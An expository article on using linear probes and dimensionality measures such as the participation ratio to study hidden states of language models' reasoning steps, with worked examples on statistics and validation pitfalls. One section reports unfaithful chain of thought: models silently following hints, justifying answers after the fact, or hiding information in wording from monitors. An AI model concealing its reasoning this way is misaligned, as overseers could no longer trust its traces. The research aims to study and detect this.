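# Linear probes on reasoning steps and the participation ratio as a measure of dimensionality

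## Reasoning traces, hidden states and the two measurements

Linear probing and dimensionality estimation are methods for studying what happens inside a large language model while it works through a problem in writing. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time, and many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Researchers record the numbers that the network computes at each step. They use a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to test whether these numbers predict some property of the step, such as its arithmetic operation or whether the final answer will be right. They also use a dimensionality estimate to measure how many separate directions the numbers vary along. Statisticians have long applied both methods to other kinds of data.

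### One problem in three steps

A school problem is enough to fix the vocabulary. It comes from GSM8K, a widely used collection of arithmetic word problems, and Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, take their examples from it. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at the farmers' market for 2 dollars each. How much does she earn a day? With an instruction to think step by step, a model might write:

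- Step 1: Janet eats 3 of the 16 eggs, so 16 − 3 = 13 remain.
- Step 2: She bakes with 4 eggs, so 13 − 4 = 9 remain.
- Step 3: She sells 9 eggs at 2 dollars each, so 9 × 2 = 18.

The answer, 18, follows. The text before it is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Writing it out greatly improves accuracy on problems of this kind. Mehrafarin and colleagues tested two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which solved 84.6% and 89.2% of the GSM8K test questions when they wrote the steps, but only 8.7% and 19.8% when they had to answer at once.

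A model processes text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The phrase "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" makes nine of them in the scheme that Mehrafarin and colleagues show, because "'s" counts separately and so does the space before 16. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second, a feed-forward network, transforms what is there. Each part adds its result to the vector and leaves the sum for the next stage, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out in one line:

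state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the newest token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Because of attention, the hidden state at the token "13" in step 1 depends on the whole text up to that point. It could contain information about the 16 and the 3, the four eggs still to subtract, or how far along the solution is. We need measurements to determine which of these it contains.

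### From steps to a table

There are a great many hidden states to choose from. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studies Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model with 42 layers and 3,584 numbers in each state, so a single token produces about 150,000 numbers and a trace of 200 tokens about 30 million. A width of 4,096 is also common, according to *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers therefore usually fix one layer at a time and reduce each step to one vector, for instance by keeping the state at the step's last token or by averaging the states of all its tokens (pooling). They then stack the vectors. N steps give a table with N rows and d columns, and each row can carry a label. For Janet's ducks, with invented numbers, the table would look like this:

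| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | … | Column 3,584 | Label: operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.42 | −1.10 | … | 0.07 | subtraction |
| Step 2 | 0.38 | −0.95 | … | 0.11 | subtraction |
| Step 3 | −0.20 | 0.64 | … | 0.09 | multiplication |

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this arrangement for GSM8K, with one state from the end of each step, addition, subtraction or multiplication as the label, and a separate table for every layer. The same rows can instead be labeled with the step's number or with whether the final answer is right. In the second case, all three rows get the same label because they belong to one solution.

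Real tables have far more rows. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave GSM8K questions to a version of LLaMA 3.1 8B without prescribing a format, and 4,820 of its answers came out in numbered steps, averaging 4.6 steps each. One row per step makes roughly 22,000 rows. These rows are not independent, which affects both measurements. The steps of one trace share a question, a vocabulary and much of their preceding text, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, describe the states of a single trace as strongly correlated.

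### Reading a label from a row

The question for the linear probe is whether a weighted sum of a row's entries gives away the label. The probe has one weight per column and a constant, and its score for a row is

score = w₁ × (column 1) + w₂ × (column 2) + … + w_d × (column d) + b

Training sets the weights using labelled rows, and the researcher then scores rows not used in training. A larger number in a column pushes the score towards one label if the column's weight is positive and towards the other if it is negative. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space, and training fits a flat boundary to separate the two classes. The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might compute the label from other information in the hidden states, and its success would then reveal less about them.

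A common way to grade a probe's scores is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases the probe catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off on the score. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three positive steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative steps score 0.6 and 0.2. The positive step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

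AUROC is useful when one label is rare. Mehrafarin and Konstas label a hidden state by copying it into a second run, in which the model has to answer the same question at once, and checking whether the right answer comes out. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, it does for only 17% of the states on average. A classifier that always predicted no would be correct 83% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it gives every state the same score. Their linear probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen average includes one task at 0.52, barely better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A good value therefore does not guarantee that a particular cut-off will sort the steps correctly.

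### Counting the directions of spread

The other question ignores the labels. The rows are points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and they might fill that space evenly or lie close to a line or a flat sheet within it. Two columns are enough to see how one tells the difference. Take four rows:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 1 minus its mean | Column 2 minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
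| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

The variance of a column is the average of its squared deviations from the mean. For column 1 that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and column 2 has the same variance. The covariance of the two columns is the average product of their deviations: (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the columns tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix collects these figures in a square grid, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so here its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). (Many programs divide by N − 1 instead of N, which rescales the whole grid and alters no proportion.)

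The variance can also be measured along a slanted direction. It is 9 along the diagonal on which both columns grow equally, and 1 along the perpendicular diagonal, on which one column grows as the other shrinks. These two directions are the principal components of the table. The first is the direction of greatest spread, and each later one has the greatest spread among the directions at right angles to those before it. The variances along them, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix scales vectors in those directions. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues always add up to the total variance, here 5 + 5 = 10, so the first component accounts for 90% of it.

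Rearranging column 2 to read 5, 3, 1, 7 from top to bottom leaves its entries and variance the same, but the covariance drops to zero and the eigenvalues become 5 and 5. The points now spread equally in both directions, a change that can't be detected from either column alone.

A table of hidden states with 3,584 columns has a covariance matrix with 3,584 eigenvalues, and researchers need a rule for turning them into a dimension. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) counts the principal components needed to reach 95% of the variance, which gives two for both of the small tables. The participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 1.2 for the first and 2 for the rearranged one, so the reported dimension depends partly on the rule. Researchers also use principal components to shrink a table before probing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*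 joins the states at three token positions into rows of 10,752 numbers and keeps 128 components.

### Why researchers look past the text

A reasoning trace is already in plain language, and anyone can check the one for Janet's problem. But a correct and readable trace may not describe how the model got its answer. Researchers call a trace that does so faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may have settled on 18 before writing step 1, so that the steps justify the answer after the fact. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, although the words do not reflect that computation. Or the choice of wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Davies and Bearman, whose review runs to October 2026, conclude that some unfaithfulness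 is already present in the most advanced public models.

In experiments summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt, and the models frequently followed it without mentioning it in the trace. These tests use only the models' inputs and outputs, but hidden states can also be compared with the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of two large models from their hidden states and compared the results with what another language model could infer from the trace so far. On questions that mostly call for recall, the predictions from hidden states were accurate far earlier than those from the trace. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at much closer rates, and for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, almost in step. However, the classifier combined the states of all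 the tokens up to a given point. Ordinary linear probes on single states did no better than chance at this task, so the result does not necessarily carry over to probes on individual steps.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, also used a linear probe to predict whether a model would call a tool (an outside program that it can run), sometimes before it had written any reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) draws a general conclusion from findings of this sort, arguing that the hidden states carry the reasoning and the visible text is secondary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that a match between a trace and some chosen internal signal may cover only part of the computation.

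Researchers often take a high probe score to mean that the model represents a property and uses it to reason. Sun and colleagues, whose probes identified step numbers with high accuracy, infer that "the model tracks where it is in the reasoning progress". Researchers also often take a low dimension to mean that reasoning is a simple process. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of many models varied along fewer than ten dimensions and described reasoning as a low-dimensional process, though they also report that models with lower dimensions did not reliably reason better. Both interpretations need testing, because each measurement has other possible causes. A probe can succeed by detecting anything that varies with the label, including the length or layout of the text, and the hidden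 states from a small set of similar steps will vary along few directions whatever the model is doing.

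## How a reasoning step is turned into one vector

To turn a reasoning step into one vector, the researcher chooses where the step begins and ends, which of its hidden states to keep or combine, and which layer to read. The resulting step vector is one row in the table of steps and represents the step in all later analysis. Different choices can produce vectors with different contents from the same trace.

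### Cutting the trace into steps

The simplest way to find the steps is to make the model mark them. Sun and colleagues used a prompt that requires every step to start with the word "Step", which gives exact boundaries. Without that requirement, 64.5% of the answers still had marked steps. The rest were written as paragraphs (11.2%), single lines (9.2%), one unbroken block (8.9%) or numbered lists (6.2%). Answers averaged 4.4 items in numbered lists, 4.6 steps when the steps were marked, and 7.6 lines when written as single lines. A vector for a line may therefore cover less reasoning than a vector for a marked step.

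Cutting at punctuation or line breaks works even if the model doesn't mark its steps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, cut hundreds of thousands of mathematics solutions this way. The exact rule affects what each step contains. In "Janet eats 3 of the 16 eggs, so 16 − 3 = 13 remain", a cut at the comma would leave the subtraction in the second piece only, while a cut at the full stop would keep the sentence whole.

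A third approach is to divide a trace by the function of each part. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 split traces into chunks and give each chunk one of eight labels, such as recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. The labels are based on the stages of problem solving in George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*. GPT-5 sets both the boundaries and the labels, so the segmentation depends on the property that the probe will predict. Human annotators checked 84 chunks, and GPT-5's label matched the majority's on 64. They did not check the boundaries. Jeong and colleagues also discarded chunks longer than 300 tokens and cut those longer than 50 to a 50-token window. The window is centred on the token where the model was least certain what to write, so the vector for a long chunk describes only the text around that token.

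### Taking one state from the end

Many researchers represent a step by a single hidden state at its end. Sun and colleagues take the state just before the next "Step" marker. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a pattern-matching program to find the end of each step. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the model the text up to step k, take the state at the final token and treat it as a summary of the reasoning so far.

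These methods are nearly the same. A hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so removing the text after step k doesn't change the state at the end of step k. The methods differ only in which token they treat as the last one, such as a full stop or the line break after it. Sun and colleagues label the state before the marker "Step 2" as 2, although it comes at the end of step 1. The state labeled 1 comes before the first step, so it mainly reflects the question and the prompt.

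Like any hidden state, a last-token state can carry information from all the earlier text, so a probe that reads a fact from it doesn't show whether the step itself supplied that fact. Jeong and colleagues tested how earlier text affects the state of a chunk's first token by blocking that token's attention to the 30 tokens before it, while leaving the text unchanged. The state then matched the chunk's own operation less well, and the drop was significant for five of the eight operations.

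Yang and colleagues object to token-level states because they mix old context with what the step adds. They instead train a network to rebuild each step from the earlier text and a short list of active features. Since the network already receives the earlier text, the features need to hold only what is new. But these features come from a network whose training started from a small language model, so they are not hidden states of the original model. A simpler way to remove shared context is to subtract the previous step's vector, which Sun and colleagues do for some of their predictors.

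### Averaging over the step

Averaging a step's hidden states preserves what its tokens share and weakens what is specific to one token. The mean may still include information from the question and earlier steps, because every hidden state in the step may carry it.

Averaging also makes it possible to define a step vector when a model reasons without text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that has a run of reserved positions before its answer. At each one, the model receives the last-layer hidden state of the previous position as input instead of a word. Because there are no sentences to separate, Chang and colleagues average a block of neighbouring states and match it to a written step by a rule of thumb. They then compare the average with the last-layer state at the end of that written step. The two kinds of vector were dissimilar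 until a trained linear map raised their cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) by 0.61. The match therefore depends on the map and on the assumption that the blocks follow the order of the written steps.

A small calculation makes the effect of averaging exact. Write the hidden state at token t of a step as

x_t = m + b + w_t

where m is the mean over all steps, b is the part that all tokens of this step share, and w_t is the part specific to token t. Let B be the covariance matrix of b across steps and W the covariance matrix of w_t within a step. Assume that w_t averages to zero and is uncorrelated with b. The mean over T tokens is

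m + b + (w_1 + … + w_T)/T

The covariance of the last term is 1/T² times the sum of the covariances of all T² pairs of tokens. If different tokens are uncorrelated, only the T pairs that match a token with itself contribute, and each contributes W. The sum is T × W, so

covariance of the mean = B + (T × W)/T² = B + W/T

A single token's state has covariance B + W, where B comes from the part shared across the step's tokens and W from the token-specific part. Suppose the shared part has variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the token-specific part has variance 1 and 9 in those directions. Single states vary mostly along the second direction (9.1 against 2). After averaging over 20 tokens, the variances are 1.05 and 0.55, so the first direction now varies more. The participation ratio also changes, although the token states are the same.

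Whether averaging helps a probe depends on how many tokens carry the difference between classes. Ignoring B, suppose two classes differ by a and the token-specific noise has standard deviation σ. If the difference is present at every token, the mean preserves it and reduces the noise to σ/√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows by a factor of √T. If it is present at only one token, such as a minus sign, the mean shrinks it to a/T, and the ratio is √T times smaller than at that token alone. For a step of 20 tokens, averaging can therefore raise or lower the ratio by a factor of about 4.5.

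Neighbouring tokens in real text are rarely uncorrelated. If the token-specific parts of two tokens k positions apart have correlation ρ_k, the same in every direction, the second term becomes

(W/T) × [1 + 2 × the sum over k from 1 to T − 1 of (1 − k/T) × ρ_k]

If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, 0.64 between tokens two positions apart, and so on, the bracket is about 7 for a step of 20 tokens. Averaging the 20 tokens then reduces the noise only as much as averaging about three uncorrelated tokens would. In practice the correlation differs between directions, and averaging preserves slow-changing directions better than fast-changing ones.

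Steps also differ in length, so the second term becomes W times the average of 1/T, which short steps dominate. If half the steps have 5 tokens and half have 45, the average length is 25, but the average of 1/T is 1/9, as if every step had 9 tokens. A linear probe could also tell short steps from long ones by the size of an offset in the mean. For example, if every step ends in a full stop whose state has a characteristic offset, the mean contains a fifth of that offset in a 5-token step and a forty-fifth in a 45-token step.

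### Choosing the layer

Zhou and colleagues use the last layer, as do Chang and colleagues for their written-step states. That layer's state determines the next token, so just before a step marker it has to favour the word "Step" regardless of what the reasoning has achieved. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* probes every layer but uses the middle one to follow the states token by token, as a compromise between early layers, which process individual tokens, and late layers, which do the computation for the task.

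Jeong and colleagues offer some evidence for using states from the middle layers. They compared the states of common words such as "is", "of" and "the" taken from chunks with different operations. In the early layers, the states from different operations were mixed together, so an early state may reflect mostly the token itself. The states separated by operation in the middle and later layers, then mixed again in the last one. The probe's scores also varied less within a chunk in the middle layers than in the early ones, which suggests that the information in the middle layers is spread over more of the chunk's tokens.

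Another option is to use many layers at once. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) take every second layer from some depth onward, because neighbouring layers often differ little. For a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, that means twelve layers from 9 to 31. They train a classifier on each layer and learn weights for combining the scores, so they don't need to search for the best layer. The combination did at least as well as single-layer probes, but it doesn't show at what depth the model holds the information.

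### Comparing pooled and unpooled probes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared ways of pooling a model's hidden states over the prompt and reasoning trace to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, probes on the last token reached an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for probes on the mean and 0.925 for probes on the maximum (the largest value of each coordinate over the text). The last-token probe did worse than both in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its output was also unstable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1.

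Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The maximum uses a small neural network and the other two share a simpler classifier, so only the comparison of 0.720 with 0.913 isolates the effect of pooling. That gap also depends on the training data. Probes trained on the models' own traces averaged about 0.86 for the last token and 0.95 for the mean. With training on responses placed in a fixed template, the last token fell to 0.53, close to guessing, and the mean to 0.84. One likely reason is that the template always ends with the same few words, so the last-token probe was trained on a kind of state that didn't appear in the test. In a separate test of single layers, using both prompt and response as input, probes with and without pooling differed by less than 0.01 from layer 8 to layer 27. Pooling helped more in the earliest layers (0.761 against 0.687 at layer 2) and in the last.

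Numerical precision can also distort such a comparison. In the first version that Chrabąszcz and colleagues submitted, average pooling scored near chance because the mean and last-token probes ran in a 16-bit number format, which rounded away the small differences that decided each prediction. The published figures come from a corrected run.

These results concern a whole prompt and trace with one label, where the last token is one among hundreds or thousands. A step may have only 20 tokens, and its end can be a natural place for the model to have completed a calculation. The comparison by Jeong and colleagues is closer to this case. They represented each chunk by its middle token or by its mean, reduced the vectors to 8 or 128 principal components and scored them along directions computed from the class averages. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight operations:

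| Model | Middle token, 8 components | Mean, 8 components | Middle token, 128 components | Mean, 128 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.807 | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.938 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.794 | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.914 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.744 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.872 |

The mean scores higher in every comparison, by 0.09 to 0.10 with 8 components and by 0.05 to 0.08 with 128. These gaps are much smaller than the 0.19 that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found over whole traces. Jeong and colleagues also tried the first and last tokens, with results broadly similar to those for the middle token. But the label describes the whole chunk, which favours averaging by the √T argument above.

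Yang and colleagues tried other labels, using features extracted from single-token states. They compared the features of each step's last token with features combined over all its tokens. The combined features were much better for predicting the step's first word, reducing perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely words left to choose from) from 49.2 to 18.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. For predicting whether the step was correct, they made almost no difference on MATH-500, with accuracies of 86.9% and 86.8%, and raised accuracy only from 72.4% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The best pooling method for one label may therefore have little advantage for another, even on the same steps.

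## What the accuracy of a linear probe shows

A linear probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of a hidden state's values can predict a property, such as the operation in a reasoning step. When accuracy is high, researchers tend to write that the model encodes the property, but this is almost always true in some form, because hidden states retain nearly everything in the text. Probe accuracy is also easy to inflate.

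### Training and scoring

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. The researcher standardises each column of the table (subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation). The probe then computes its weighted sum, the score, and converts it into a probability p that the label is 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training looks for the weights and the constant that minimise a loss, which Mehrafarin and Konstas write in the standard form:

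loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)] + (α/2) × (w₁² + … + w_d²)

The sum runs over the N training rows, and y is a row's label, 1 or 0. The first part grows when the probe gives the right label a low probability. A row with p = 0.88 adds 0.13 to the sum if its label is 1, and 2.13 if its label is 0. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. At the minimum the weights satisfy

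w = 1/(αN) × Σ (y − p) × (the row's entries)

so the trained probe is a sum of its own training rows, each weighted by the error that remains on it. With a very strong penalty and equal classes, every p stays near 0.5 and the weights point from the average of one class to the average of the other. Without any penalty, perfectly separable classes leave the loss with no minimum, since doubling the weights always lowers it.

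Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values of α between 0.0001 and 1,000. They trained the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative states but scored all the states in their natural proportions. To get held-out scores, they split each task's questions into five groups (folds), trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until every state had a score from a probe that had not been trained on its question.

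A linear probe's accuracy measures its agreement with the labels, so it is only as reliable as they are. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* alters one step of a trace and tests whether Gemma-2-9B-IT ignores the error, corrects it or follows it. A probe classified the three reactions with 99.9% accuracy when a keyword rule supplied the labels, but the same kind of probe on the same hidden states reached only 75.0% when another language model supplied them. The keyword labels depended partly on the kind of alteration, which the probe could detect. The language model's labels are also flawed. A probe for ignored errors reached 79.4% accuracy against them but only 66.7% against human labels on 198 cases, where answering "ignored" every time would have scored 60.6%.

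### The text sets the limit

Because a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, it can't contain more information about a label Y than those tokens do. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If I(Y; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y, then for any function f

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an earlier language model. They argued that the two sides are equal if no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. For current models, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states. They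 found no collisions in billions of tests on six models and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the proof's main results concern the last token's final state, and the proof assumes that the model's starting weights come from a continuous random distribution.

Averaging a step's states or keeping only some principal components may lose part of the information, but neither can add any.

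The limit also holds for labels about the model's own future, such as whether its final answer will be right. If the model always picks the most probable token, the text so far determines the answer, and anyone with a copy of the model could find it by continuing the text. If the model samples its tokens, neither the text nor the hidden state contains the later random draws.

### What "easy to read" means

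Mutual information ignores the effort of extraction. An encrypted message has high mutual information with its contents, yet it is useless to a reader without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore restricts the reader to a chosen family of predictors, V. In the notation of Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, the uncertainty that remains after seeing R is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

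H_V(Y | R) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f[R](Y)

The usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without R:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains the linear probes, the held-out loss of a well-trained probe estimates V-information.

Suppose two columns have entries of +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and the label is 1 when the signs match. The columns determine the label completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But the best a linear probe can do is predict p = 0.5 for every row. Its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights, and the usable information is 0. If a later layer adds a third column containing the product of the first two, the probe needs only that column, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. Usable information can therefore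 grow with processing, although mutual information can't, because a layer can do a calculation that the probe can't.

### Comparing with a text baseline

To test whether the model has made a property easier to read, researchers also train a classifier on the text alone. They often use TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give more weight to rare ones. A probe that beats this baseline uses a more convenient form of the information, but no more information than the text contains.

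*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies a Qwen3-8B assistant that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. In a version trained to decide immediately, a probe applied just before the decision predicted it with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text classifier that read only the conversation. In the ordinary version, which reasons first, the probe reached 0.664 before the reasoning began and the text classifier 0.631, a difference well within the spread of the estimates. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but this figure has no matching baseline because the text classifier did not read the reasoning, which may state the decision in words. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of a trace may simply recover what the model has just written.

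The result also depends on the strength of the baseline. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT provided 0.41 bits more than a code that only identifies each word, but only 0.16 bits more than fastText, a set of ready-made word vectors, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. In Finnish, BERT provided 0.06 bits less than fastText. The data-processing inequality rules this out for perfect probes, but an estimate from limited training data can have the wrong sign. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, with up to 50,000 word features, 50,000 character-sequence features and other properties of the output, then measures the gain from adding hidden states.

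Adding the hidden states to the baseline is better than comparing the two separately. If a hidden state has information only about the unusual cases that the words alone get wrong, it will score poorly by itself, and a direct comparison would suggest that it contributes nothing. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by training one probe on the baseline features joined to the hidden state, and another on the baseline features joined to zeros. The difference between the two probes' scores is the hidden state's contribution. In ELMo, an older language model, a separate comparison made part-of-speech information beyond the baseline appear to fall from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With the joined inputs, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, half the apparent decline. For reasoning steps, the baseline features could be the step's words, length and number.

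### Why training accuracy means nothing here

All of this assumes scores on new data, because the score on the training data can be perfect for any labels at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a flat boundary can achieve. The points must be in general position, which means that they have no special alignment, such as three points on one line in a plane. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. A division that a boundary could already achieve stays achievable with the new point on at least one side. If some boundary for that division can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift either way puts the point on either side, and the division counts twice. Forcing a boundary through a point removes one dimension of freedom. With D adjustable numbers, which for a probe with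 a constant is d + 1, this gives

C(N + 1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D − 1)

and, starting from C(1, D) = 2,

C(N, d + 1) = 2 × [the sum over k from 0 to d of the binomial coefficient (N − 1 choose k)]

In a plane (d = 2), a line can produce all 8 possible labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six points. The matching-signs example is one of the two labellings of four points that a line cannot produce. In general, a linear probe can produce every labelling of N points in d dimensions when N is at most d + 1, and half of them when N = 2(d + 1).

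In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used 750 questions and hidden states with 5,120 dimensions. Because 750 is far below 5,121, one more than the number of dimensions, a flat boundary could separate the questions under all 2^750 labellings, including those assigned by coin toss. With 10,242 questions, coin-toss labels would still be separable half the time. Their probe also scored 100% on held-out questions, which Cover's result doesn't explain. They traced that accuracy to format differences between the source datasets.

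The condition of general position matters less than it may seem. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points with special alignments can be divided in fewer ways. Hidden states often lie close to a lower-dimensional sheet, but points that are close to a sheet without lying exactly on it can still be in general position. A probe can then separate them by their tiny deviations from the sheet, but this requires very large weights, which the penalty discourages.

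Perfect training accuracy doesn't prove that a probe is bad, either. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, describes its author's 25 years of teaching students, based on Cover's argument, to avoid spaces with many dimensions relative to the sample size. The author dropped the lesson because several kinds of classifier kept giving good results in those conditions.

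### Steps from the same problem

Held-out steps must also come from problems that are not in the training set. Suppose 100 problems have five steps each, and the label marks whether the problem's final answer is right. Suppose also that the labels are assigned to problems by coin toss, so there is no real pattern to find. If each step vector has a 1 in a column that belongs to its problem and 0 in the others, a probe trained on some steps from every problem can still predict the labels of the remaining steps perfectly, because it can learn each problem's label from its column. Real hidden states have no such columns, but the similarity between steps of one problem can raise held-out accuracy in the same way.

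If the 500 steps are split at random into 400 for training and 100 for testing, the probe gives a positive weight to the columns of problems labelled right and a negative weight to the rest. Almost every test step has another step from the same problem in the training set, since the chance that the other four are all in the test set is about 0.15%. The probe will therefore score about 99.9% even on random labels. If all five steps of each problem are kept together in either the training set or the test set, the columns of the test problems have no weight, every test step gets the same score, and accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level.

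This grouped split is the standard remedy. It also gives a more realistic sample size. Because all steps of a problem share one label, the test set contains 20 independent labels, not 100. All five folds together contain 100 independent labels, so at 50% accuracy the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if the 500 rows were independent.

The leak between folds that share a question can be small. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* groups its folds by question and reports that ungrouped folds change accuracy by at most 2 points. One likely reason is that its label can differ between continuations of the same question, so recognising the question helps the probe less. The risk is greatest for labels that apply to a whole trace, such as whether the final answer is correct.

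### Picking the best layer

Researchers can train a probe on each layer of a 40-layer model, and they often report the best result. Suppose that none of the probes can predict the label and the test set has 100 independent rows. Each layer's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of 40 independent results would average about 61%. With 750 rows, that average would fall to about 54%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but part of the reported layer's lead is still due to chance.

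Nested cross-validation removes the inflation in accuracy that comes from choosing a probe's layer and penalty on the same problems used to score it. An outer loop sets aside a fifth of the problems. An inner loop divides the remaining four fifths again, tries every layer and penalty, and picks the best combination. The researcher then retrains that probe on the four fifths and scores it once on the problems set aside. The process is repeated for the other fifths. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) gives the number of fits as outer folds × inner folds × configurations, which is 6,400 for 5 outer folds, 4 inner folds, 40 layers and 8 penalties. It also cites evidence that the inflation grows with the number of configurations and is worst for samples in the low hundreds.

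Every choice that uses labels should likewise be made on the training data alone. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) demonstrates this on random labels. Choosing the most promising columns from all the data before cross-validation gave results far better than chance. When the columns were chosen within each training set, the classifier got 31 of 60 cases right (51.7%).

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies nested selection to 444 programming tasks, with 50 splits. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. Neighbouring layers were statistically indistinguishable, so the peak of a layer-by-layer curve is weak evidence about where a model encodes a given piece of information.

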